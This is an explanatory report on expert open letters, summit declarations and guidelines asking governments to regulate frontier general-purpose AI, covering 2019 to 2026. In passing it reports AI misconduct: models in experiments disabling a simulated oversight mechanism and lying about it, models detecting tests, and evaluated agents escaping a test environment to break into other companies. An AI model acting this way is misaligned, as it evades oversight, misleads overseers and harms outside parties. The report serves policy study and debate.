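# What experts ask governments to do about advanced general-purpose AI

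## Advanced general-purpose AI and why governments are asked to act

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming, making images or operating a computer. Narrow AI systems do one job, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Since 2023, groups of scientists, former political leaders, campaigners and AI company staff have published statements asking governments to control how companies develop the most capable general-purpose systems. The signatories speak only on their own behalf, and their statements have no legal force. Governments have produced guidelines, joint declarations and a few laws on the same subject.

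The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a shared account of the evidence. Governments commissioned the series at their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 100 experts worked on this second edition, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report contains no policy recommendations. It covers only research published before December 2025, so some of its statements about what AI cannot do are already out of date.

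### How developers build and run a model

A general-purpose model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. The model acquires its skills through training rather than having them written in by hand. Developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, or answers to maths and coding problems that a computer can check. They cannot fully predict which abilities the model will gain, and they often cannot explain why it gave a particular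 answer.

When someone asks a trained model to plan a trip, the model applies the weights it already has. Engineers call this step inference. Newer "reasoning" models do better on hard problems because they do more computation during inference, working through intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can also turn a model into an AI agent by giving it a goal, a memory and tools such as a web browser. An agent acts on other computer systems with little human supervision.

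Some current rules apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of calculations (a compute threshold). Developers can make a model more capable by using more computation when it runs, without bringing it any closer to that threshold. Rules triggered by public release would also miss models that companies use only internally. Leading companies have more capable models in-house than the ones they offer to the public, and outsiders see little of how they use them. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall them.

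A frontier model is a general-purpose model at least about as capable as the best in existence. The term is relative, so a model can stop qualifying when better ones appear. Few organisations can afford to build a frontier model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and on current trends the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Developers in the United States and China produced almost nine in ten of the notable models of 2024. This concentration makes regulators' work easier because they have only a handful of companies to watch.

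In December 2026 the strongest models can attack computer networks without human direction and find flaws in the cryptography that protects the internet. They could do neither a year earlier. In the Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no real cyberattack that AI had carried out from start to finish, and wrote that models lacked the numerical precision to break encryption. By September 2026, Bengio was describing agents that had launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in early December the developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses that each had found separately.

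### Misuse, loss of control and harm to society

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) is a short consensus paper by 25 researchers, published in *Science* in 2024. It divides the risks in the usual way, warning of malicious use, an irreversible loss of human control, and large-scale social harm. The Safety Report uses nearly the same scheme but puts loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside everyday failures such as invented facts.

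Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in a computer intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions. It is harder to tell whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent overall, because better detection would also increase the number recorded.

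Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without a malicious user, because a model can learn something other than what its developers meant to teach. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a model "misaligned" when its goals conflict with what people intended. Misalignment becomes dangerous when a model can also get round its supervisors, and laboratory experiments have produced evidence of that ability. After researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done.

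Experts disagree about how much weight to put on such results. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. In their view, that would require a system with the necessary capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity.

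Seven months later, a UN scientific panel of 40 experts found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three conditions had come together outside the laboratory, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This finding depends partly on how loss of control is defined. The panel includes any situation in which people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop a system. The Safety Report requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and people did halt this incident. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is first author of the *Science* paper, so agreement among the three should not count as three independent opinions.

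AI can harm society even when it works as intended and is used by well-meaning people. Employment is the clearest case so far, though the evidence is mixed. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment. Other research found that since late 2022 employment has fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same occupations has held steady or grown. If AI is the cause, no single company or user is to blame, and no test of one model before release would have revealed the problem. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also include worsening inequality, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance among the possible harms to society. They expect companies, governments and militaries to hand more decisions to AI because human checking is slow and expensive. People could lose control this way without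 any AI system seizing it.

### Why the request goes to governments

A company that builds a model pays for the chips and the staff, but other people suffer much of the harm the model causes. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, for example, the harm falls on that person. Bengio, Clare and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure, because the cost of developing the product doesn't include some of the harm it does to society. Lawsuits could make companies pay for some of that harm. But a victim may have to trace the harm to a particular design choice, with responsibility spread across the developer, the firm that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user. It is unclear how well existing liability law will handle such cases.

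Competition discourages caution. A firm that holds a model back for more tests risks losing customers to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure when they believe their rivals will press ahead. Bengio told the Security Council that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race. A rule that binds every competitor would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, but no company can impose such a rule on the others. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Companies can change these plans, however, and there is little evidence yet on how well voluntary measures work over the long term.

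Developers also know more than regulators about what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how it scored on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting trade secrets, and independent researchers cannot afford to rebuild a frontier model to check. A government can compel disclosure, but this helps only partly because the developers' own knowledge is incomplete. In 2025, several of them added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes reassuring results less reliable. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues doubt that governments can build enough testing expertise quickly, so they want developers to have to prove that their systems are safe.

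Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" about when governments should act: rules written too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In July, the UN panel warned in its first report that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to the UN (2026). At the report's launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", UN News (2026) reported.

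Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had already taken the same position, arguing that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. To address the dilemma, they propose writing rules now that take effect only when AI reaches certain capabilities. Strict requirements would apply automatically if progress is fast and relax if it slows. This is a sensible design for people who disagree about the future, but it depends heavily on tests that can detect when a model has reached those capabilities. They concede in the same paper that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

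### From open letter to treaty

The texts that ask for or impose such rules differ in whom they bind. In rough order of legal force:

- An expert statement binds nobody. Scientists who met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023 called for coordinated global action against misuse and loss of control. Statements of this kind informed later official negotiations, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for digital technologies.
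- A guideline is official advice. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. Its practical weight comes from the law behind it, since following the code helps a company to comply with the EU's AI Act.
- Governments endorse a summit declaration together, and it commits them politically but not legally. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 they recognised that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI.
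- In a voluntary company commitment the promise comes from the developers. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them undertook to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models.
- A statute binds everyone it covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to share information about certain risks.
- A treaty binds the states that join it. The Biological Weapons Convention predates modern AI but already affects it: researchers who study how far a model helps with weapons development risk breaching the convention by accident.

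Requests can start as voluntary measures and later become legal duties. For example, developers at first chose to write safety frameworks, and a few jurisdictions have started to require parts of that practice by law.

### The six tasks

Taken together, the expert statements ask governments to do six things.

1. Governments should set limits. They have to decide how likely and how severe a harm may be before it is unacceptable, and draw red lines: things an AI system must never do, or that nobody may use it for.
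2. They should build an authority that can oversee developers and enforce the rules. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want national institutions with strong technical expertise, the power to act swiftly and far more money than governments had planned.
3. Developers should have to prove that a frontier model is safe, through a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and through independent evaluation by people whom the developer does not control.
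4. Governments should prepare for incidents and emergencies. That includes making developers report accidents and protecting employees who speak up.
5. They should be able to slow or halt development if a model shows worrying capabilities, and should build that capacity before they need it.
6. They should agree rules with other countries, and find ways to check that each side is keeping to them.

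## The expert statements and what they ask for

Fourteen texts published between March 2023 and October 2026 contain most of these requests. The shortest is a single sentence, and the most detailed is a research paper with a plan for laboratories, companies and regulators.

### Two open letters in 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute is a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter called on AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The labs carried on training, and the institute later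 wrote that the letter "was not heeded" in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026).

In May 2023 the three company heads, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, did sign a warning, along with hundreds of scientists, TIME reported. The Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, had written the one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement proposes no policies. Its organisers thought people found it hard to voice their worst fears about AI, and wanted to show them how many others shared those fears.

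### The programme in *Science*

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* is the most detailed of the fourteen texts. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The paper first calls for research, because nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable autonomous system reliably safe, and training bigger models will not solve that problem.

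"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls for two kinds of research. The first would help developers catch a model that produces false but convincing output, make it behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, and understand its inner workings instead of testing it by trial and error. The second would give governments better tools, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a model is inclined to use them, and defences for when people misuse AI despite safeguards. The paper estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

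The legal half of the plan begins with gathering information about AI development. Governments should make developers register their frontier models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and should monitor how companies use supercomputers. Outside auditors should work on the developer's premises from the start of a model's development. They should be able to inspect the model's internals ("white-box" access) and train it further themselves, because a model that lacks a dangerous skill in tests may show it after some extra training. An auditor who can only type in questions would miss this.

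Developers would then have to make a safety case before taking high-risk steps. They would identify the hazards, describe the safeguards, show that the system will not cross certain red lines, and make claims specific enough to be proved wrong. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already work this way. Governments set the acceptable level of risk, employ experts to check the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims turn out to be false. The paper also argues that this rule has a political advantage. People who expect little from AI can accept it as well as people who expect a great deal, because it is easy to show that a weak system is safe.

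Some future systems might be able to evade human control. The paper says governments should be ready to license the development of such systems, restrict their autonomy in important social roles, halt work on them, and require security that could keep out hackers working for a foreign state. Until the laws exist, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, which state what a company will do if it finds a particular dangerous capability in its model. These measures are meant only for the few most powerful systems, and small, predictable models and low-risk academic research should be spared the paperwork.

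The plan sets no acceptable level of risk, no budget for the new institutions and no date. It calls for those institutions to be able to broker international agreements, but does not explain how one country would check on another.

### Four meetings of Chinese and Western scientists

Some of the same people addressed international issues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of small meetings. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Nineteen people signed its statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Six of them also co-wrote the *Science* paper, and both texts contain the request for a third of research budgets. The Ditchley group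 wanted compulsory registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to preserve the ability to shut down a system that crosses a red line, along with every copy of it, though nobody knows how to do that for a model whose weights anyone can download.

The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines, one of which would forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves without human approval. It also suggested enforcing the lines through trade, by giving a country full access to world markets only if an international audit found that its AI rules met a global standard. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists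 Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), which mentions no commitment.

In Venice in September 2024 the scientists moved on to machinery. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals:

- **Emergency preparedness.** National AI safety authorities would meet in an international body and agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", meaning warning signs that set off a response.
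- **Safety assurance.** A model below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, and a state could require independent experts to approve that case before training continues. Monitoring would go on after release.
- **Verification research.** Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay independent researchers to work out how a state could check a developer's safety claims and, eventually, another state's. Audit trails in software and special mechanisms on AI chips are two candidates.

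The Ditchley and Beijing groups had asked for a third of research budgets, while the Venice group said its proposed funds should reach "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research. At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, participants including Hinton and Yao asked for safety assurances from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

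The Chinese signatures are the main reason to take the dialogues seriously as diplomacy. Ya-Qin Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu, and another Ditchley signatory, HongJiang Zhang, chaired the Beijing Academy of AI. Their signatures can show that senior figures in both countries accept a list of limits, though the signatories have no power to commit either government.

### Former leaders and a mass petition

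On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting in New York. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI ran the campaign. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories, who included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, the only calendar deadline in this group of texts.

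The organisers do not endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. On the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, they outline three layers of enforcement: a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They had hoped states would endorse a first set of red lines at the India summit in February 2026. In late September 2026, two of the three organisers were still calling on governments to open negotiations, so a working agreement by 31 December looks very unlikely.

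In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people endorsed the ban, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the political left and right. The statement does not specify who would impose the ban or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The policy analyst Dean Ball complained about this lack of detail, and the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a show of agreement is what motivates people to work out the details.

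The Elders, a group of former presidents and other leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, published the declaration *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* on 27 March 2026. Its 16 signatories include Bengio and Russell, but also scholars such as Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman, who are better known for their criticism of AI's present effects. The signatories write about weapons, surveillance, misinformation, and the electricity and water that data centres use, but not about loss of control. They reject the idea that AI moves too fast to regulate, and they call for a more inclusive global dialogue in which the UN has an essential role. They propose no deadline or means of enforcement.

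### Company staff and campaigners in 2026

In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a public letter asking their employers to be more open about risks (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In a much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, of 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

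*Pacing the Frontier* is concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. One week before it was published, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which its agents also hacked into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The disclosure probably encouraged people to sign. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both of their companies endorsed the statement.

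Two groups of campaigners followed in September. CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect published their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) on the 24th, during the UN General Assembly. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. They want governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. Each company now sets, measures and judges its own limit. The signatories would replace these limits with one common threshold that independent bodies verify. An authority with legal powers would enforce the rules, including for models that a company uses only internally.

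Five days later, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts demanded an immediate worldwide halt to the development, financing and sale of frontier AI. The count comes from the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the statement, which sets five conditions for lifting the halt: independent certification, disclosure of safety spending and incidents, human rights and environmental checks backed by criminal liability, a ban on capabilities that people cannot reliably control, and strict controls in critical sectors such as health and finance. It is the only one of the fourteen texts that includes investors among its addressees.

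The letter of October 13 is narrower. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment, which means keeping a model cut off from outside networks during training and testing. The body would also keep a register of serious security incidents. In September, leading companies had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The scientists argued that voluntary measures were not enough, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

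| Date | Statement | Who signed | Addressed to | Main request | Deadline | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | Pause letter | Over 30,000 people | AI labs, then governments | Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | Immediate | Government moratorium if labs refuse |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Hundreds of scientists, three company heads | Nobody in particular | Make extinction risk a global priority | None | None |
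| Oct 2023 | IDAIS, Ditchley | 19 scientists and policy experts | Governments, developers | Registration, audits, red lines | None | Shutdown of systems that cross a line |
| Mar 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Chinese and Western scientists | Governments, developers | Five red lines | None | Market access depends on an audit |
| May 2024 | *Science* paper | 25 authors | Governments, companies, funders | Research, oversight, safety cases, power to halt | None; build capacity "now" | Licences and liability |
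| Sep 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Chinese and Western scientists | States | Preparedness, safety assurance, verification research | None | Audits, market access |
| Jul 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Chinese and Western scientists | Governments, developers | Safety assurances, verifiable red lines | None | International coordination |
| Sep 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Over 200 people, 70 organisations at launch | Governments | International agreement on red lines | End of 2026 | Treaty, regulators, inspectorate |
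| Oct 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Over 50,000 people | Nobody in particular | Ban until science and public agree | None | None |
| Mar 2026 | The Elders' declaration | 16 people | Governments | Regulation and inclusive dialogue | None | None |
| Jul 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Over 1,200 company staff | US government | Tools for slowing development | None | Part of what the tools must provide |
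| Sep 2026 | Statement on RSI | 22 organisations, 9 people | Governments | Limit on recursive self-improvement | None; open talks "now" | Independent authority |
| Sep 2026 | Moratorium call | Over 60 organisations and experts | Governments, companies, investors | Halt to frontier AI | Immediate | Binding agreement, criminal liability |
| Oct 2026 | Scientists' letter | About 400 scientists | Governments, developers | Containment standards, incident register | Immediate for developers | International body |

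The requests have become more specific since 2023, though not steadily. The extinction statement proposed no policy to enact, while the October 2026 letter describes a body with two defined jobs. But the superintelligence statement and The Elders' declaration are both vaguer than the *Science* paper that preceded them. This is partly because 50,000 people can agree on a sentence more easily than on details such as auditors' access rights, which a group of 25 authors can settle.

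Company staff have also become more prominent, although some of them were outside scientists a few years ago. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan co-wrote the *Science* paper as Berkeley professors, and both signed *Pacing the Frontier* as vice-presidents, Song at Meta and Dragan at Google. Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, signed too. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan for one "would be negligent". That fits his complaint about the superintelligence statement, which called for a ban without a mechanism for it. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted a mechanism for a slowdown but took no position on when to use it.

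### How far the signatories represent the field

None of these lists is a sample of expert opinion. The Global Call's organisers invite people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" and review each submission, so their list reflects prominence. The pause letter was open to anyone, and in its first days it carried false signatures, including one in the name of AI researcher Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio. No organiser reports how many people read a text and declined to sign it. LeCun is one person known to have declined. Reuters noted that he did not sign the October 2026 letter either.

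The lists also overlap heavily, so a minister learns much less from the fourteenth text than from the first. Bengio signed at least ten of the fourteen. CeSIA and The Future Society organised both the Global Call and the statement on recursive self-improvement. The website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Beijing red lines as evidence of scientific consensus, but Bengio, Hinton and Yao signed both.

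Only employees of certain companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so it is the one statement for which a signing rate can be estimated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprinted a count from the evening of the launch, when 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI division had signed, or about 4% of the three together. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. They also include people who aren't researchers, since a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* includes recruiters and sales staff. Of the 1,134 signatories at that point, 267 were anonymous. The total had risen to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Most employees still had not signed, perhaps because they disagreed, were cautious or had not got round to it.

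Even those who signed the same sentence wanted different things, as their comments on the letter's website show. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

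Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants far stronger action, objected to this vagueness clause by clause. The signatories want time to "address emerging risks", which Soares suspected the public would take to mean better security after the recent break-ins, while many signatories had in mind AI systems that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording is as ambiguous as possible, but considered this the right choice because it attracted more signatories. The ambiguity also makes the letter less useful to governments, which can cite 1,200 employees in favour of building a way to slow or stop AI development but can't tell how many of them would want to use it, or when.

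Company staff have seen models that outsiders have not, so their belief that AI research may soon be automated deserves some weight, but they also have a motive to promote it, because it makes their employers look valuable. When company heads began calling for a pause that September, Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, responded sensibly in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Greer argued that nobody should trust "self-interested billionaires" to regulate themselves, but that people should believe them when they call their own technology dangerous.

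Surveys are a better guide to the wider field. For the best-known one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, though about two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but were split on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. So in late 2023 researchers widely supported the extinction statement and the request for more safety research, but not the pause letter. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and they answered almost three years before the break-ins of July 2026.

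More recent evidence is thinner. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, interviewed 25 AI researchers and described people at the top companies as more worried about automating their own job than any other. The interviews help show what insiders fear, but there are too few to estimate how many share those fears. The polling released with the superintelligence statement found that about two in three US adults opposed creating superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. That result is relevant to the ban's second condition, public support, but not to the first.

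### The "normal technology" objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the premise behind most of these texts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity or the internet, saying it may transform society, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Even after electric motors worked, factories took decades to reorganise around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes can kill people, because organisations there must change how they work and regulators already demand evidence. This would give society time to notice and correct problems.

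They also doubt that a more intelligent system is automatically more powerful. A system's power depends on what people let it access, and engineers have many ordinary ways to limit that, such as restricted permissions, monitoring, audits and fail-safes. They argue that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction well enough to justify drastic policy.

They therefore propose a different programme. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands. They argue that such a policy is brittle, because it fails as soon as someone copies or leaks a model, and that it concentrates power in the few companies that remain. They would rather make society resilient by putting defences where the harm would occur. For instance, a model that drafts a marketing email cannot detect whether the user is a fraudster, but an email provider can filter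 out phishing. They do support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are also in the *Science* paper.

One reply is that much of what the experts propose depends on how AI develops. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right and dangerous capabilities arrive slowly, the strict rules that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose would relax, and under the Venice plan most models would face only light testing. This reply is weaker for measures that start at once, such as registration, on-site auditors and a new regulator, because they cost money whether or not the danger arrives.

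The two sides also disagree about whether defences will hold. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues include resilience in their research plan, but expect AI systems to become able to get round defences people have built. Stronger defences would have to use AI, and would help only if developers had learned to make that AI safe.

The break-ins of July 2026 are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the "normal technology" view. Slow adoption gave no protection, because the agents escaped from a developer's own test environment and reached other companies even though no customer had deployed them. However, LeCun blames such incidents mainly on engineering failures rather than on an existential risk from AI, and better isolation of test systems is the sort of ordinary remedy that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Both readings can be true, but they differ on what happens when the next model is better at finding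 holes in the isolation.

The objection is strongest against the superintelligence statement and the moratorium, whose supporters would stop development before anyone has shown that ordinary controls fail. It hardly applies to the October 2026 letter, because a reader who accepted all of *AI as Normal Technology* could still want containment standards and a public register of incidents.

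## Government guidelines and summit declarations, 2019 to 2026

Governments began agreeing on texts about AI in 2019, four years before the first of these expert statements. By December 2026 they had produced or sponsored more than a dozen such texts. None is legally binding, but signatories can embarrass one another over broken promises, and lawmakers borrow from the texts.

The texts have no enforcement behind them, so the choice of verb matters a lot. A government that "commits" to something has made a promise that others can check. One that "recognises" a need has agreed only that the need exists. A single meeting would fulfil a promise to "explore" an idea.

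### Guidelines for AI of every kind

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in May 2019. All 36 members at the time and six other countries signed up. They agreed that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, and be transparent and safe, and that someone should always be accountable for it. The principles have no legal force, but the OECD expects adherents to do their best to follow them. A month later the G20 endorsed a version, which brought in China and Russia. When OECD members revised the text in May 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that behaves in undesired ways. This comes close to the scientists' worry about loss of control, but the OECD left others to decide when a system's behaviour calls for such steps.

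Fifty-two experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), which no government signed. The guidelines set out seven requirements, such as human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination, with a checklist for companies. The group nearly included red lines as well. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and one of its members, was assigned to draft them, and his candidates included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), Metzinger complained that other members, many of them from industry, had insisted on deleting the phrase "red lines". The published version uses "critical concerns" instead. EU legislators later drew on the guidelines for the AI Act of 2024, which bans some forms of social scoring.

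The widest agreement is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time. Under the recommendation, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. These limits apply to how people use a system, regardless of its capability. China adopted the recommendation despite running one of the world's largest surveillance programmes. Member states have to report on their progress every few years, but face no penalty for doing nothing.

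In October 2023 the G7 countries published a code of conduct under the Hiroshima process. Unlike the other three documents, it is written for the developers of the most advanced systems. Its eleven actions include testing models before release, publishing their limitations and protecting their weights from theft. The G7 also listed some of the dangers that worry the scientists, including help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code is voluntary, and since 2025 companies have been able to report to the OECD on how they follow it.

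Even within the Hiroshima AI Process, some governments are more concerned with everyday crime than with catastrophe. In its speech *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, Norway dwelt on fraud, citing record losses in Japan in 2025 from scams that used AI. The speaker also accepted that companies have a legitimate complaint about having to meet different rules in each country.

None of these four documents sets a point at which a model becomes too capable to train or release. A developer could explain its system clearly, check it for bias, put a named person in charge of it, and then start training a model ten times as capable. The omission is understandable, because in 2019 and 2021 the drafters mostly had in mind software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or recognises faces. A rejected applicant needs fairness and transparency, but these help much less when a model could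 teach someone to make a pathogen and a government has to decide whether the developer should release it at all.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Two days after the G7 published its code, the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the resulting declaration, as did the EU. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the summit the first high-level political process between countries to focus on advanced models. It describes the declaration as a political commitment to identify shared risks and study them together.

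The Bletchley declaration kept much of the older vocabulary. Computer Weekly noted that the signatories still listed fairness, explainability, bias and privacy among the matters that need attention. They also warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them. In the text, which IT-Online reproduced, governments "affirm" that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. But they only "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

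A week later, British ministers told Parliament that the country had to tackle AI's risks to enjoy its benefits, according to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The most durable results of Bletchley are probably the Safety Report and the summits themselves. Opinio Juris observes that governments like the format because it is informal and flexible. This flexibility also lets each host change the summit's focus, as France soon did.

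At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments and companies produced three texts.

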